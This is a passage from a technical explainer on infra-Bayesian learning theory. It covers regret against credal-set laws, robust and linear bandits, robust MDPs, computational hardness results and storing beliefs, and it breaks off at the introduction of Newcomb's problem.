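A learning agent starts with a class of laws and must learn from experience which ones it can rely on. An environment *satisfies* a law Λ if, for every policy π, the distribution over histories that π produces in that environment belongs to Λ(π). Realizability means only that the true environment satisfies at least one law in the class. A household robot, for example, could use laws with precise probabilities for furniture and very wide credal sets for people.

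### Regret against a law

As with the partial hypothesis about the alternating coin, the benchmark is the reward guaranteed to someone who knows only the law. This benchmark, V_Λ, is the highest lower expectation of utility that any policy achieves under Λ. The regret of π against Λ is V_Λ minus the lower expectation of utility under Λ(π). It is also π's largest shortfall from V_Λ in any environment that satisfies Λ. A class of laws is *learnable* in the same sense as a class of universes, with this regret replacing ordinary regret.

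Suppose the owner of a two-lever machine resets the odds before every pull and can base them on everything the agent has done. Under the "left law", the left lever always pays a coin with probability at least 0.6, and the right lever's odds can be anything. Under the "right law", the levers swap roles. Each law guarantees an expected 0.6 coins per pull to someone who knows it holds. The agent knows that at least one of the laws holds.

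The agent can start with the left lever and track its shortfall, which is 0.6 times the number of pulls, minus the coins received. If the left law holds, the shortfall reaches b at some point in T pulls with probability at most e^(−2b²/T), by a version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows the odds to change. Suppose the agent switches to the right lever for good once the shortfall reaches b = √(T ln T / 2). Under the left law, it switches with probability at most 1/T. Under the right law, it loses at most about b coins before switching. With 10,000 pulls, b is about 215 coins, compared with a guarantee of 6,000. With a million pulls, b is about 2,630 coins, compared with a guarantee of 600,000.

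This agent never learns the odds, which may never stabilize, and it may not find the better lever. If the left lever always pays with probability 0.6 and the right one with 0.95, the agent almost certainly stays on the left. It then earns on average 0.35 fewer coins per pull than it could, but it has practically no regret against either law.

Low regret is a stronger requirement when the class contains more laws. Suppose we add a "generous law", under which the right lever pays with probability at least 0.9. The environment just described also satisfies this law, so a policy with low regret against all three laws must earn nearly 0.9 per pull there. Appel and Kosoy (2025) show in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that, in any environment, a policy with low regret against every law in the class earns at least roughly the highest guarantee among the laws that environment satisfies.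 The agent can therefore exploit a harmless environment, as long as some law in the class describes what makes it harmless. If a law allows only one environment, regret against it is ordinary regret. Adding many such precise laws can make the class unlearnable, because traps become a problem again.

The table compares benchmarks, in coins per pull, for two environments. In the "alternating" one, the left lever always pays on even pulls and the right lever never does. On odd pulls, the left lever pays with probability 0.6 and the right lever always pays.

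| Benchmark | Constant odds (0.6 and 0.95) | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| best policy for the true environment | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| best single lever in hindsight | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| best guarantee among the three laws | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The middle row is also the agnostic benchmark if the policy class contains only "always left" and "always right". This benchmark is higher than the guarantee in both environments and requires no laws, so one may wonder why anyone would use the guarantee instead.

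### The cost of competing with hindsight

Problems arise when a policy covers many steps. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that plays repeated episodes against an opponent whose actions it cannot see. The paper shows that competing with the best response in hindsight is statistically hard, because the regret can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

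For example, suppose a safe opens after the right sequence of 30 presses on two keys, and each episode allows one attempt. After every press, a light shows whether the sequence is correct so far, but a hidden opponent randomly chooses, separately for each press, whether green means "correct" or "wrong". The light therefore carries no information, and the agent learns only whether the safe opened. The best policy in hindsight enters the correct sequence every time. There are more than a billion sequences, so the agent would typically need hundreds of millions of attempts to find the correct one.

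If the rules also let the opponent keep the safe shut, the guaranteed reward is 0 and every policy attains it. The guarantee is then an achievable but very undemanding benchmark, since an agent that never opens the safe has no regret.

Tian and colleagues measure regret against the game's minimax value, the reward that a player who knows the game can guarantee. Their algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) after T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, however many actions the opponent has.

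### Robust bandits

The machine with the changing odds is a *robust bandit*, the simplest setting in which to study regret against a law. Kosoy and Pathak define it as a game of T rounds. The learner has a known class of hypotheses, each of which assigns a credal set of outcome distributions to every arm, and one hypothesis h\* is true. In each round:

- the learner picks an arm x;
- an adversary, who may use the whole history, picks a distribution from h\*(x);
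- the learner sees an outcome y from that distribution and receives the reward r(x, y), where r is a known function.

The guarantee of an arm is its lowest expected reward over h\*(x), and V\* is the guarantee of the best arm. The regret is

R = T·V\* − E[total reward].

Regret can be negative, because the adversary need not make the choices that are worst for the agent. The outcome can contain much more than the reward, which helps if the regularities in the world concern things the agent is not rewarded for.

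When the number of arms k is small, the learner can ignore the hypotheses and use a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits. These algorithms earn within about √(kT) of the best single arm in hindsight. Under h\*, the arm with the best guarantee would have earned at least V\* per round on average, so R is at most about √(kT). For two levers and a million pulls, this bound is about 1,400 coins. But with a million arms, √(kT) equals the number of rounds, so the bound is useless.

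Kosoy's original paper on the subject, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025), leaves small sets of arms to existing algorithms and studies classes in which playing one arm also provides information about the others.

### Equations that link the arms

In Kosoy's setting, each hypothesis is a system of linear equations that the outcome distribution must satisfy, given the arm. Kosoy and Pathak use a version that is easier to write down. Arms and outcomes are vectors, and the mean outcome m must satisfy

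C m + B x + d = 0,

where the learner doesn't know the matrices B and C or the vector d. The adversary may use any distribution with such a mean.

Suppose a café chooses an advertising budget x and observes how many cups of tea and coffee it sells. Total sales average 200 + 30x, but the split between tea and coffee varies unpredictably. If coffee earns less per cup, the guaranteed profit for a budget is the profit when everyone orders coffee. The café has to learn the numbers 200 and 30 but does not need to model the split. Ordinary linear bandits are the special case where the equations fully determine the mean reward.

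Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the outcomes have not yet refuted. It picks the hypothesis with the highest guarantee and plays the best arm under it. The true hypothesis is very probably still in the set, so this guarantee is very probably at least V\*. If the rewards meet the guarantee, there is no regret. If they fall clearly short, the average outcome must lie outside what the chosen hypothesis allows, so the algorithm can discard that hypothesis and others like it.

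This works although the adversary can change the mean outcome in every round. As long as the learner repeats an arm, all the means lie in the same convex set, so their average lies in it too. After n plays, chance moves the observed average by only about 1/√n. The learner can thus lose roughly n · 1/√n = √n before the shortfall stands out from the noise. If it discards its chosen hypothesis m times, after stretches of n₁, n₂, … rounds, its total loss is proportional to

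√n₁ + √n₂ + … ≤ √(mT).

In the linear setting, m depends on the dimensions and grows only logarithmically with T, because each refutation reduces the remaining uncertainty along some direction in the hypothesis space. The regret is therefore of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can improve the exponent for the whole setting, since ordinary linear bandits already require √T. If the best arm's guarantee exceeds the alternatives by a fixed gap, Kosoy obtains regret that grows only with the logarithm of T.

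The learner may never identify h\*. If the café's customers happened to buy equal amounts of tea and coffee every day, the learner could not rule out an equation that requires them to. But as Kosoy and Pathak point out, the learner does not need to learn about possibilities that the adversary never uses.

### When the bound becomes useless

In Appel and Kosoy's notation, with κ for their condition number, Kosoy's bound is of order

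Z² · (1 + 1/sin θ) · κ · √(WT),

where Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses and W is the number of equations. The number of arms and the number of outcomes do not appear.

The factor κ is large if a small relative error in a hypothesis can change its predictions a lot. For example, if an equation for some arm is 0.01 · m = 0.005, then m is 0.5. Changing the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.011 lowers m by 9 percent, although an error of 0.001 may be tiny compared with the hypothesis's other coefficients.

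The angle θ is the smallest angle at which the solutions of the equations cross the boundary of the set of possible outcomes. Suppose the mean outcome must lie in a disc of radius 1, the reward is the horizontal coordinate, and the hypothesis for some arm is that the vertical coordinate equals c. The allowed means then form a horizontal chord of the disc. The guarantee is the lowest mean reward on this chord, which is −√(1 − c²) at the left end, and sin θ is √(1 − c²).

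If c = 0, an error of 0.02 in c changes the guarantee by only 0.0002. At c = 1, where the line just touches the disc, the guarantee is 0, but at c = 0.98 it is −0.2. A learner that mistakes c = 0.98 for c = 1 loses up to 0.2 per round, and noticing the mistake corrects its estimate of c by only 0.02, which may not help much with the next arm. The factor 1/sin θ is about 5 at c = 0.98 and grows without limit as the line approaches the edge of the disc. Kosoy's lower bounds for particular cases show that the regret can depend on both θ and κ.

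### A general measure of difficulty

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear equations. An action can be anything, including a policy for a whole episode, and the observation can be everything that happens during the episode. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. To measure how hard a class of models is to learn, they adapt the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for precise models.

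Suppose the agent has a forecast F, which gives a distribution over observations for each action. A model causes trouble if it guarantees much more than the agent expects to earn under F, while the observations that the agent expects are compatible with the model, or nearly so. Such a model could be true without the agent noticing what it is missing. Appel and Kosoy measure compatibility by the distance from F(a) to the nearest distribution in M(a). If F gives a coin a probability of 0.8 and M allows anything from 0.7 to 1, the distance is 0. They use the squared Hellinger distance,

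D²(p, q) = ½ Σ (√p(o) − √q(o))²,

under which the distance would be 0.0067 if M allowed at most 0.7.

Their "fuzzy" coefficient, dec(ε), is the value of a game. The agent picks probabilities for its actions, and an opponent then assigns weights to the models that add up to at most 1. The opponent maximises the weighted average of

(the best guarantee under M) − (the expected reward under F),

subject to the condition that the average squared distance from F to M, with the same weights and the agent's action probabilities, is at most ε². The coefficient for the class is the value of this game under the worst forecast.

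In the lever example, suppose the forecast gives both levers a probability of 0.6 − δ, which contradicts both the left and right laws. The agent's best response is to pull each lever half the time. It then expects to fall short of the guarantee by δ, and the average squared distance to either law is about δ²/3.8, because only one lever's pulls contribute to the distance from each law. If δ is small, the opponent can give the laws full weight. If δ is larger than about 2ε, the opponent must reduce the weights to satisfy the condition, which also reduces the agent's loss. The value therefore peaks at about 2ε, when δ ≈ 2ε.

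The regret is at most about 2T · dec(ε) plus a term for overestimated rewards, where ε² is the total squared forecasting error divided by T. If the forecasting error grows only logarithmically, then, ignoring logarithmic factors, this bound is of order √T when the coefficient dec(ε) is proportional to ε and T^(3/4) when it is proportional to √ε. The lower bounds are weaker. For a coefficient proportional to √ε, they show only that the regret must be at least about √T. Together with the upper bound, they still show that, when good forecasts are possible, a class is learnable at a rate T^p with p below 1 exactly when its coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε.

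The forecasts come from a betting market like the one in Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete models, with one bettor for each model. For a finite class of n models, the total squared error over any number of rounds is at most ln(2n/δ) with probability 1 − δ. For a million models and 99 percent confidence, this bound is about 19.

A forecast can be accurate in this sense and still be misleading. Suppose the true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose reward is always 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is compatible with the model, so its error is 0, but it overestimates the arm's reward. (With precise models this cannot go on for long, because an accurate forecast also predicts the reward correctly.) Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits when the forecasts overestimate the reward.

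In Kosoy's linear setting, the method replaces the factor Z² in the bound with Z. For a class with 100 dimensions, this makes the bound 100 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### Learning a robust MDP

Appel and Kosoy also apply the method to robust MDPs with unknown credal sets. The agent plays T episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. It sees the states and rewards but not which distributions nature picks. If the rewards satisfy a condition that roughly keeps an episode's total at or below 1, the regret is of order

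H · √(S³AT).

They compare this with Tian and colleagues' bound of H² · S^(1/3) · A^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which has an extra factor of H because rewards in that setting can be as high as 1 in each step. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes with ten states and two actions. The better exponent is therefore mostly of theoretical interest so far, especially as the new algorithm is not computationally efficient.

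The exponent 2/3 in the older bound arises because estimates of future losses lag behind changes in the opponent's play. *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a state has a loss of 0 for most of the game and then a loss of 1 per visit. Suppose the change affects only the last 10,000 of a million episodes. A running average never rises above 0.01, so the estimated losses in those episodes add up to at most 100, while the real losses add up to 10,000. A learner that forgets old data faster adapts sooner, but its estimates are noisier.

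Liu and colleagues avoid the lag with an algorithm that weighs whole tables of predicted losses against each other, and obtain regret of order √T. They point out that Appel and Kosoy's bound does not carry over to the games they study, where both players move at once. In a robust MDP, nature picks a distribution after the agent has acted, so the benchmark is the value of a game played in turns. In matching pennies, that value is 0 for a player who must show their coin first, so low regret against it guarantees nothing, whereas a player who moves at the same time as the opponent can guarantee winning half the time.

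They also use a benchmark that *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) introduced, which is stricter than that of Tian and colleagues. It assumes the worst only among the moves the opponent used in each state, rather than all possible moves. If the opponent never changes its policy, regret against this benchmark is ordinary regret, so the learner can exploit a predictable opponent without having a law for it in advance.

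### Predicting with sets

All of these learners are judged by their rewards. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, asks how well a learner can predict when the true hypothesis allows several answers. For each input x, the true hypothesis h\* gives a set of possible labels. In a computer program, for instance, the rules of the language allow only certain symbols to come next. The learner predicts a set α and then sees one label y. The prediction is correct if

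y ∈ α ⊆ h\*(x).

If y is not in α, the learner was overconfident. If α contains a label that h\* rules out, the learner was underconfident, because someone who knew h\* would have excluded that label. The condition does not require α to equal h\*(x), since no learner could discover that a label is permitted if it never appears.

A learner may not notice that it was underconfident. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, the labels are 0 and 1, and one number k always has the label 1. Every other number can have either label at any time. If the learner predicts {0, 1} for k, it makes a mistake, but observing the label 1 doesn't reveal the mistake.

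A reasonable strategy is to predict {0, 1} for a number until it has appeared √T times, always with label 1, and then to predict {1} until a 0 appears. The learner is underconfident at most √T times, because it can only be underconfident about k. It is overconfident at most once for each number that appears more than √T times, and fewer than √T numbers do. In a million rounds, it makes at most 2,000 mistakes.

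If only n different numbers can occur, the learner can instead predict {1} for each number until it sees a 0, and make at most n − 1 mistakes however long the game lasts. Kosoy shows that no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer over n² rounds. With a thousand candidates for k, this bound is 999 mistakes. If each of the thousand hypotheses gave a single label, a learner could discard at least half of the remaining hypotheses after every mistake, and would make fewer than ten mistakes.

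Kosoy proves that in ambiguous prediction, the smallest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is either constant, of order √T up to logarithms, or proportional to T, depending on the class of hypotheses. Classical online prediction has only the constant and linear rates. *Apple tasting*, in which the learner gets feedback only when it predicts 1, has all three, and Kosoy shows how to translate any apple-tasting problem into an ambiguous one with the same number of mistakes. These results assume that the true hypothesis is in the class and that there is no noise.

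### A prior over laws

The algorithms for particular settings come with bounds that hold for every law in the class. There is also a general recipe, which corresponds to Bayes-optimal choice. The agent assigns a probability ζ(Λ) to each law Λ and picks the policy that maximises

Σ ζ(Λ) · (lower expectation of utility under Λ(π)).

Such a policy is *infra-Bayes optimal*. If a countable class of laws is learnable and every law in it has positive probability, infra-Bayes optimal policies learn the class. The earlier proof for precise agents also works here, because regret against a law is also never negative. The bound for each law again contains the factor 1/ζ(Λ).

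The maximin rule fails if we combine all the laws into a single credal set for each policy and one of the laws is very vague. Suppose one law allows anything to happen. The combined set then includes an environment that never gives any reward, so every policy has a guarantee of 0 and the agent has no reason to learn anything. If we use a prior over the laws instead, the vague law adds 0 to the value of every policy, so the choice depends only on the other laws. If the vague law has probability 0.5, the left law 0.3 and the right law 0.2, a single pull of the left lever is worth 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18 and a pull of the right lever is worth 0.12.

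Critics find this mixture of probabilities and worst cases odd. The agent averages over laws and takes the worst case within each law, but the distributions within a law are themselves ordinary probability distributions. If the agent uses laws because it cannot assign a probability to the truth, it is unclear what justifies assigning probabilities to laws.

Kosoy replies that the class of hypotheses may omit the truth and still contain a useful law that the truth satisfies. An agent could start with a simplicity prior over complete hypotheses, which would take far too much computation to use, and replace each hypothesis with a manageable law that leaves out the details. The laws inherit the hypotheses' probabilities. On this account the prior has a fairly ordinary meaning, but much depends on how one picks the replacements, because a vaguer law lowers the guarantee that the agent plans around.

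Kosoy also interprets the weights as setting how much regret the agent accepts under each law, rather than as degrees of belief. Complex laws take longer to learn, so no single regret bound can cover laws of unlimited complexity. The factor 1/ζ(Λ) therefore allows more regret for complex laws. I find this defence of the weights more convincing, because one environment can satisfy several laws at once, so the weights cannot in general be the probabilities that each law holds.

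Anyone who objects to a single prior over laws can use a credal set of priors instead. If the set contains one prior, this reduces to the infra-Bayes optimal rule. If the set contains every prior and the agent applies the worst case to regret, the agent minimises its maximum regret over all laws.

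## How much computation do planning and learning take?

The regret bounds in the previous section are stated in rounds of interaction and don't include the computing time between them. An agent can therefore have a good regret bound but need too much computation to choose its next action. For example, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps a weight for every table of predicted losses on a fine grid. With five steps per episode, two states at each step and 1,000 episodes, the grid contains about 6 × 10²⁶ tables.

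An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some polynomial in the size of its input. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists for the *NP-hard* problems mentioned earlier.

Kosoy and Pathak require a learner's running time to be polynomial in T, the number of rounds, and in the size of the problem's description. Its regret must also be at most a polynomial in that size times T^(1−α), for some fixed α above 0. If regret only had to grow more slowly than T, a slow learner could meet the time limit by waiting. For example, a learner that needs 2⁵⁰ steps to choose a good arm could play arbitrary arms for 2⁵⁰ rounds, after which 2⁵⁰ steps are no longer many compared with T. Its regret would eventually become negligible relative to T, but only after about 10¹⁵ wasted rounds.

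Planning without learning is often manageable. Linear programming solves ordinary discounted MDPs in polynomial time. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (2026) covers robust MDPs in which each transition probability may differ from an estimate by a limited amount. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration, which alternately evaluates and improves a policy, finds the best policy in a number of arithmetic operations that does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. Without rectangularity, planning can be NP-hard, as an earlier section explained. A learner must also plan with hypotheses that it is still revising.

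### A fast learner for linear robust bandits

Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time learner for linear robust bandits with regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. As before, arms and outcomes are vectors, and the mean outcome m of arm x satisfies C m + B x + d = 0 for some unknown B, C and d. The reward is r(x, y) = aᵀx + bᵀy, with known a and b. The new restriction is that the arm set and the outcome set must both be Euclidean balls, such as intervals, discs or solid spheres. The solution set of the equations must also stay clear of tangency to the outcome ball, as in Kosoy's earlier bound.

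The café from the previous section fits if its possible sales of tea and coffee form a disc. If we write the budget and the average sales as one vector, w = (1, budget, tea, coffee), the equation tea + coffee = 200 + 30 · budget confines w to a three-dimensional subspace of a four-dimensional space. Without noise, the learner could find this subspace from three days, two with the same budget but different splits between tea and coffee, and one with another budget. With noise, a single observation can't establish a new direction with certainty, so the learner encloses its observations in an ellipsoid and stretches it as evidence comes in.

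Kosoy and Pathak first describe a simpler algorithm with regret of order T^(2/3). Scale both balls to radius 1. The ellipsoid consists of all vectors w with wᵀV⁻¹w ≤ 1, where V is a matrix that the learner updates. For an arm x and an outcome y, call

ρ(x, y) = wᵀV⁻¹w, with w = (1, x, y),

the novelty of y. It is at most 1 inside the ellipsoid. The learner plays in blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

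1. For every arm x, it treats a mean outcome m as feasible if ρ(x, m) ≤ 1.
2. If some arm has no feasible mean, it picks that arm. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest guaranteed reward over its feasible means.
3. It plays this arm n times and computes the average outcome ȳ.
4. If ρ(x, ȳ) > 1, it adds w̄w̄ᵀ to V, where w̄ = (1, x, ȳ), which stretches the ellipsoid toward w̄. Otherwise it leaves V alone.

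The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n. Every vector (1, x, m) has length at least 1, so at first no arm has a feasible mean and the learner may start with any arm.

The choice of arm is optimistic because the ellipsoid covers only what the learner has evidence for. It may omit an arm's worst outcomes, so the arm's score can exceed its true guarantee. With high probability, every point of the ellipsoid is within about 1/√n of the true subspace, because stretching introduces only the noise in an average of n outcomes. An arm's score is therefore at least its true guarantee minus about 1/√n.

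### Why there are few updates

An update multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + ρ(x, ȳ), which is more than 2 because the average lay outside the ellipsoid. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of that determinant, so it grows by at least 41 percent each time. But the volume cannot keep growing at this rate, because w̄ has squared length at most 3 and each update therefore adds at most 3 to the sum of V's eigenvalues. If w has q coordinates, the determinant starts at n^(−q), and comparing the two growth rates gives at most

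q (4 + 2 log₂ n)

updates. For the café, q is 4. With blocks of a million rounds, the learner makes at most 175 updates, however long the game lasts.

A block that ends in an update may go badly throughout and lose an amount proportional to n. In any other full block, the average outcome was among the means the learner considered feasible, so the average reward was at least the chosen arm's score. That score was the highest available, and hence at least V\* − 1/√n or so, where V\* is the best arm's guarantee. Such a block loses about √n, and there are at most T/n of them. The total regret is roughly

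n log n + T/√n.

Longer blocks increase the first term and reduce the second. If we ignore the logarithm, the two terms are equal when n^(3/2) = T, so n = T^(2/3) and each term is about T^(2/3). For a billion rounds, that means blocks of a million rounds and a regret on the order of one million, compared with about 32,000 for √T.

### Ending a block early

Fixed-length blocks waste time. In the first block, the learner plays the same arm a million times, although a single outcome already lies far outside the ellipsoid. The improved algorithm ends a block as soon as the evidence justifies an update.

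It starts with V equal to the identity matrix and replaces the sharp boundary between feasible and infeasible outcomes with a penalty. The score of an arm is

U(x) = min over y of [r(x, y) + λρ(x, y)],

where y ranges over the whole outcome ball and λ is a number to choose later. The analysis relies on one fact. With high probability, an outcome's reward can fall short of the arm's guarantee v\*(x) by at most c√ρ(x, y), where c depends on the dimensions and only logarithmically on T. In other words, only a novel outcome can be a bad surprise. It follows that

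r(x, y) + λρ ≥ v\*(x) + λρ − c√ρ ≥ v\*(x) − c²/(4λ),

because λρ − c√ρ is lowest at √ρ = c/(2λ). The highest score is therefore at least V\* − c²/(4λ). Since the score of the chosen arm is also at most r(x, y) + λρ(x, y) for every y, we can insert the average outcome ȳ of the block's first n rounds. The loss so far is then at most

λ · nρ(x, ȳ) + n · c²/(4λ).

The learner can compute nρ(x, ȳ) after every round, and it ends the block when this number reaches 1, though the last round can raise it as high as 4. The learner then adds n w̄w̄ᵀ to V. Averaging over n rounds reduces the squared noise to about 1/n, and the weight n cancels this, so a long block adds no more error than a short one. The determinant of V at least doubles with every completed block, so there are at most about log T blocks.

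Each block adds about λ and each round adds about 1/λ, for a total of λ log T + T/λ. Setting λ = √T makes this total √T, up to logarithmic factors. The first block now lasts one round, because the novelty of any outcome is at least 1 when V is the identity. According to Kosoy and Pathak, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, found the improvement from T^(2/3) to √T.

The new bound does not contain the condition number κ from Kosoy's older bound, but the factor 1 + 1/sin θ is now squared, where θ is the angle at which the solutions cross the boundary of the ball. If sin θ is 0.2, the squared factor is 36 instead of 6.

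### From max-min to one maximisation

The learner still has to find the highest-scoring arm among infinitely many, and each score is itself a minimum. Trying the arms one by one is infeasible in high dimensions. Duality turns the inner minimisation into a maximisation.

A parabola is the upper edge of all its tangent lines. For a single number w, this means that λw² is the maximum over z of zw − z²/(4λ), which is reached at z = 2λw. The same holds for the penalty:

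λ wᵀV⁻¹w = max over z of [zᵀw − zᵀVz/(4λ)].

The score is now a minimum over y of a maximum over z. For a fixed arm, the expression is linear in y and concave in z, so a minimax theorem allows us to swap the two. The minimum over y is then easy, because the lowest value of a linear function on a unit ball is minus the length of its coefficient vector. Let z₀, z_X and z_D be the parts of z that multiply the 1, the arm and the outcome in w. The result is

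U(x) = max over z of [aᵀx + z₀ + z_Xᵀx − ‖b + z_D‖ − zᵀVz/(4λ)].

The learner can therefore maximise over x and z together. The product z_Xᵀx can create several peaks, so simple hill climbing may miss the highest one. But one can write the problem as a quadratic objective with six quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that problems of this kind with a fixed number of constraints can be solved to any chosen precision in polynomial time. An error of 1/T in the score adds at most 1 to the total regret, and the learner solves the problem only once per block. Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments, so it is unclear how fast the method would be in practice.

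### Small changes that make the problem NP-hard

The result depends heavily on the smoothness of the two balls. Suppose the arms form a cube instead, while the outcomes still form a ball. Take a network of points with links between some of them. An arm gives every point i a number xᵢ between −1 and 1. For each link between points i and j, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the mean outcome at γ(xᵢ − xⱼ), where γ is small. The reward is one further coordinate, which the adversary wants to make as negative as possible. Large differences use up room in the unit ball and leave the adversary less, so the guarantee is

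−√(1 − γ² Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²), with the sum over all links.

The best arm maximises the sum, which reaches its maximum at some corner of the cube, where every xᵢ is 1 or −1. Each corner divides the points into two groups, and the sum is four times the number of links between them. Finding the best arm therefore means finding the division that cuts the most links, an NP-hard problem called maximum cut. With 50 points, the cube has only 100 faces but about 10¹⁵ corners.

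The computation needed depends on how many corners the set of arms has. If the arms form a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, there are few corners, and randomising over them is at least as good as playing any other arm. A standard bandit algorithm on the corners is then fast.

The problem is NP-hard when the *outcomes* form a simplex, even if the arms form a ball. Kosoy and Pathak again prove this using maximum cut. I find this the most discouraging of their results, because a simplex is the natural shape when there are finitely many possible outcomes and the hypothesis restricts their probabilities.

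The third change keeps both balls but lets the coefficients of the outcome depend on the arm, so the equations contain products of arm, outcome and hypothesis. These *trilinear* constraints still belong to the setting in which Kosoy proved regret of order √T without considering computation. Finding the best arm can now encode the search for the largest clique in a network, which is the largest group of points that are all linked to each other. Every arm in this construction has exactly one possible mean outcome, so the difficulty does not come from considering the worst case. A precise agent that knew the equations would face the same NP-hard problem.

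All three proofs concern planning with a known hypothesis. They extend to learning because a fast learner can be turned into a fast planner. To plan, we can run the learner in a simulation where the adversary always picks a nearly worst outcome. If the learner's regret is low, most of the arms it plays have nearly the best guarantee, so the arm from a randomly chosen round probably does too.

Easy planning does not guarantee easy learning. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, each hypothesis is given by a hidden set U of, say, 10 points out of 100, and each arm is also a set of 10 points. An outcome assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of points. Under the hypothesis, every pair inside U gets a 1, and the other pairs can get any number in that range. The reward is the average over the pairs inside the chosen arm. Planning is trivial because an agent that knows U can choose U as its arm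 and get a reward of 1.

Suppose the adversary has a network that contains a clique of 10 points. In every round it shows a 1 for each pair with a link and a 0 for each pair without one, which is consistent with any U that is a clique. An arm that is not a clique lacks a link for at least one of its 45 pairs and loses at least 1/45 per round, so a learner with low regret has to find a clique. The learner sees the entire network in the first round and gets no new information later, but it lacks the computing power to search 17 trillion sets of ten points. The search is NP-hard as the network and the clique size grow, and a fast planner for known hypotheses would not help.

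### Storing a belief by its corners

An infra-Bayesian agent must also store its belief, which is usually an infinite set of a-measures. The program described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* keeps only the a-measures that can determine a lower expectation. It drops any a-measure for which another gives a lower expectation for every utility function, and any that is a weighted average of others. For one pull of a lever that pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, it keeps two a-measures. Updates create no new corners, as explained earlier, so the number of stored a-measures never grows.

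The program also compresses histories. If pulls are independent, it needs only the numbers of pulls and rewards for each arm, not their order.

The initial number of corners can still be a problem. With 20 arms and a separate interval for each, the set of possible success probabilities has 2²⁰ corners, or about a million. A disc has infinitely many, so this method could not store the beliefs that Kosoy and Pathak's learner handles with a single matrix. Mixing hypotheses by probability can also multiply the corners, so ten hypotheses with two corners each can produce 1,024 combinations. An agent can avoid this by storing the hypotheses separately, because the lowest value of the mixture is the weighted sum of their lowest values.

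Choosing a policy is probably the more serious limit. At every step, the program evaluates each policy on a finite list, which works for problems with one state and a few actions. But with two actions and two possible observations, ten rounds already allow about 10³⁰⁸ deterministic policies. The program handles only finite outcomes, small sets of hypotheses and problems whose state doesn't change.

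### Episodic robust MDPs

Appel and Kosoy asked in 2025 whether a polynomial-time learner could achieve regret of order √E over E episodes in robust MDPs. The question still appears to be open. The table compares the closest results, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that don't depend on E.

| Learner | Regret | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | E^(2/3) | yes |
| *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* | √(LE) if the opponent changes policy L times, and never above E^(2/3) | yes |
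| Appel and Kosoy | √E | no |
| Liu and colleagues | √E | no |

The fast learners run a small bandit algorithm for each state and step. This takes little computation but makes the estimates hard to coordinate. Liu and colleagues prove that one such method can have regret of order E^(2/3) if it restarts its bandit algorithms on a fixed schedule, even when the opponent changes policy at most once. The method in the table's second row avoids this by adjusting its restarts to the changes it detects.

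A fast √E learner exists for agents that can observe the opponent's actions, but in a robust MDP the opponent is nature, whose choices the agent cannot observe.

Liu and colleagues also leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can match their bound. A positive answer would also settle much of Appel and Kosoy's question. If the credal sets have finitely many corners, a robust MDP can be treated as a simultaneous-move game in which nature picks a corner for every possible action before seeing the agent's choice. In Liu and colleagues' games, the opponent must fix a memoryless policy for each episode, so the case where nature reacts to earlier events within an episode would remain open.

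## What if the environment responds to the agent's policy?

People, companies and other programs that have read an agent's source code, or know how similar agents behave, can react to what it *would* do as well as to what it has done. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and it does better on careful days because it has fewer accidents. But if the manufacturer then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys take longer than the careful days suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

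An environment μ cannot directly describe a response to the agent's policy, because its probabilities depend only on the history and the latest action. Two policies that have produced the same history and now take the same action therefore face the same probabilities for the next observation. But a policy also includes the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions, and everything it would do after histories that never occur. If the observations depend on these, no single μ is correct for every policy.

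Some predictors do fit the definition, such as the Omega that bet against Bob, because the result of each bet came after Bob's reply. Bell and colleagues also point out that an ordinary MDP is enough if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy. Problems arise when the predictor responds to the probabilities with which an agent randomises its actions, or when the agent observes something that depends on a choice it has not made yet.

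### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor called Omega has already predicted the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to one-box.

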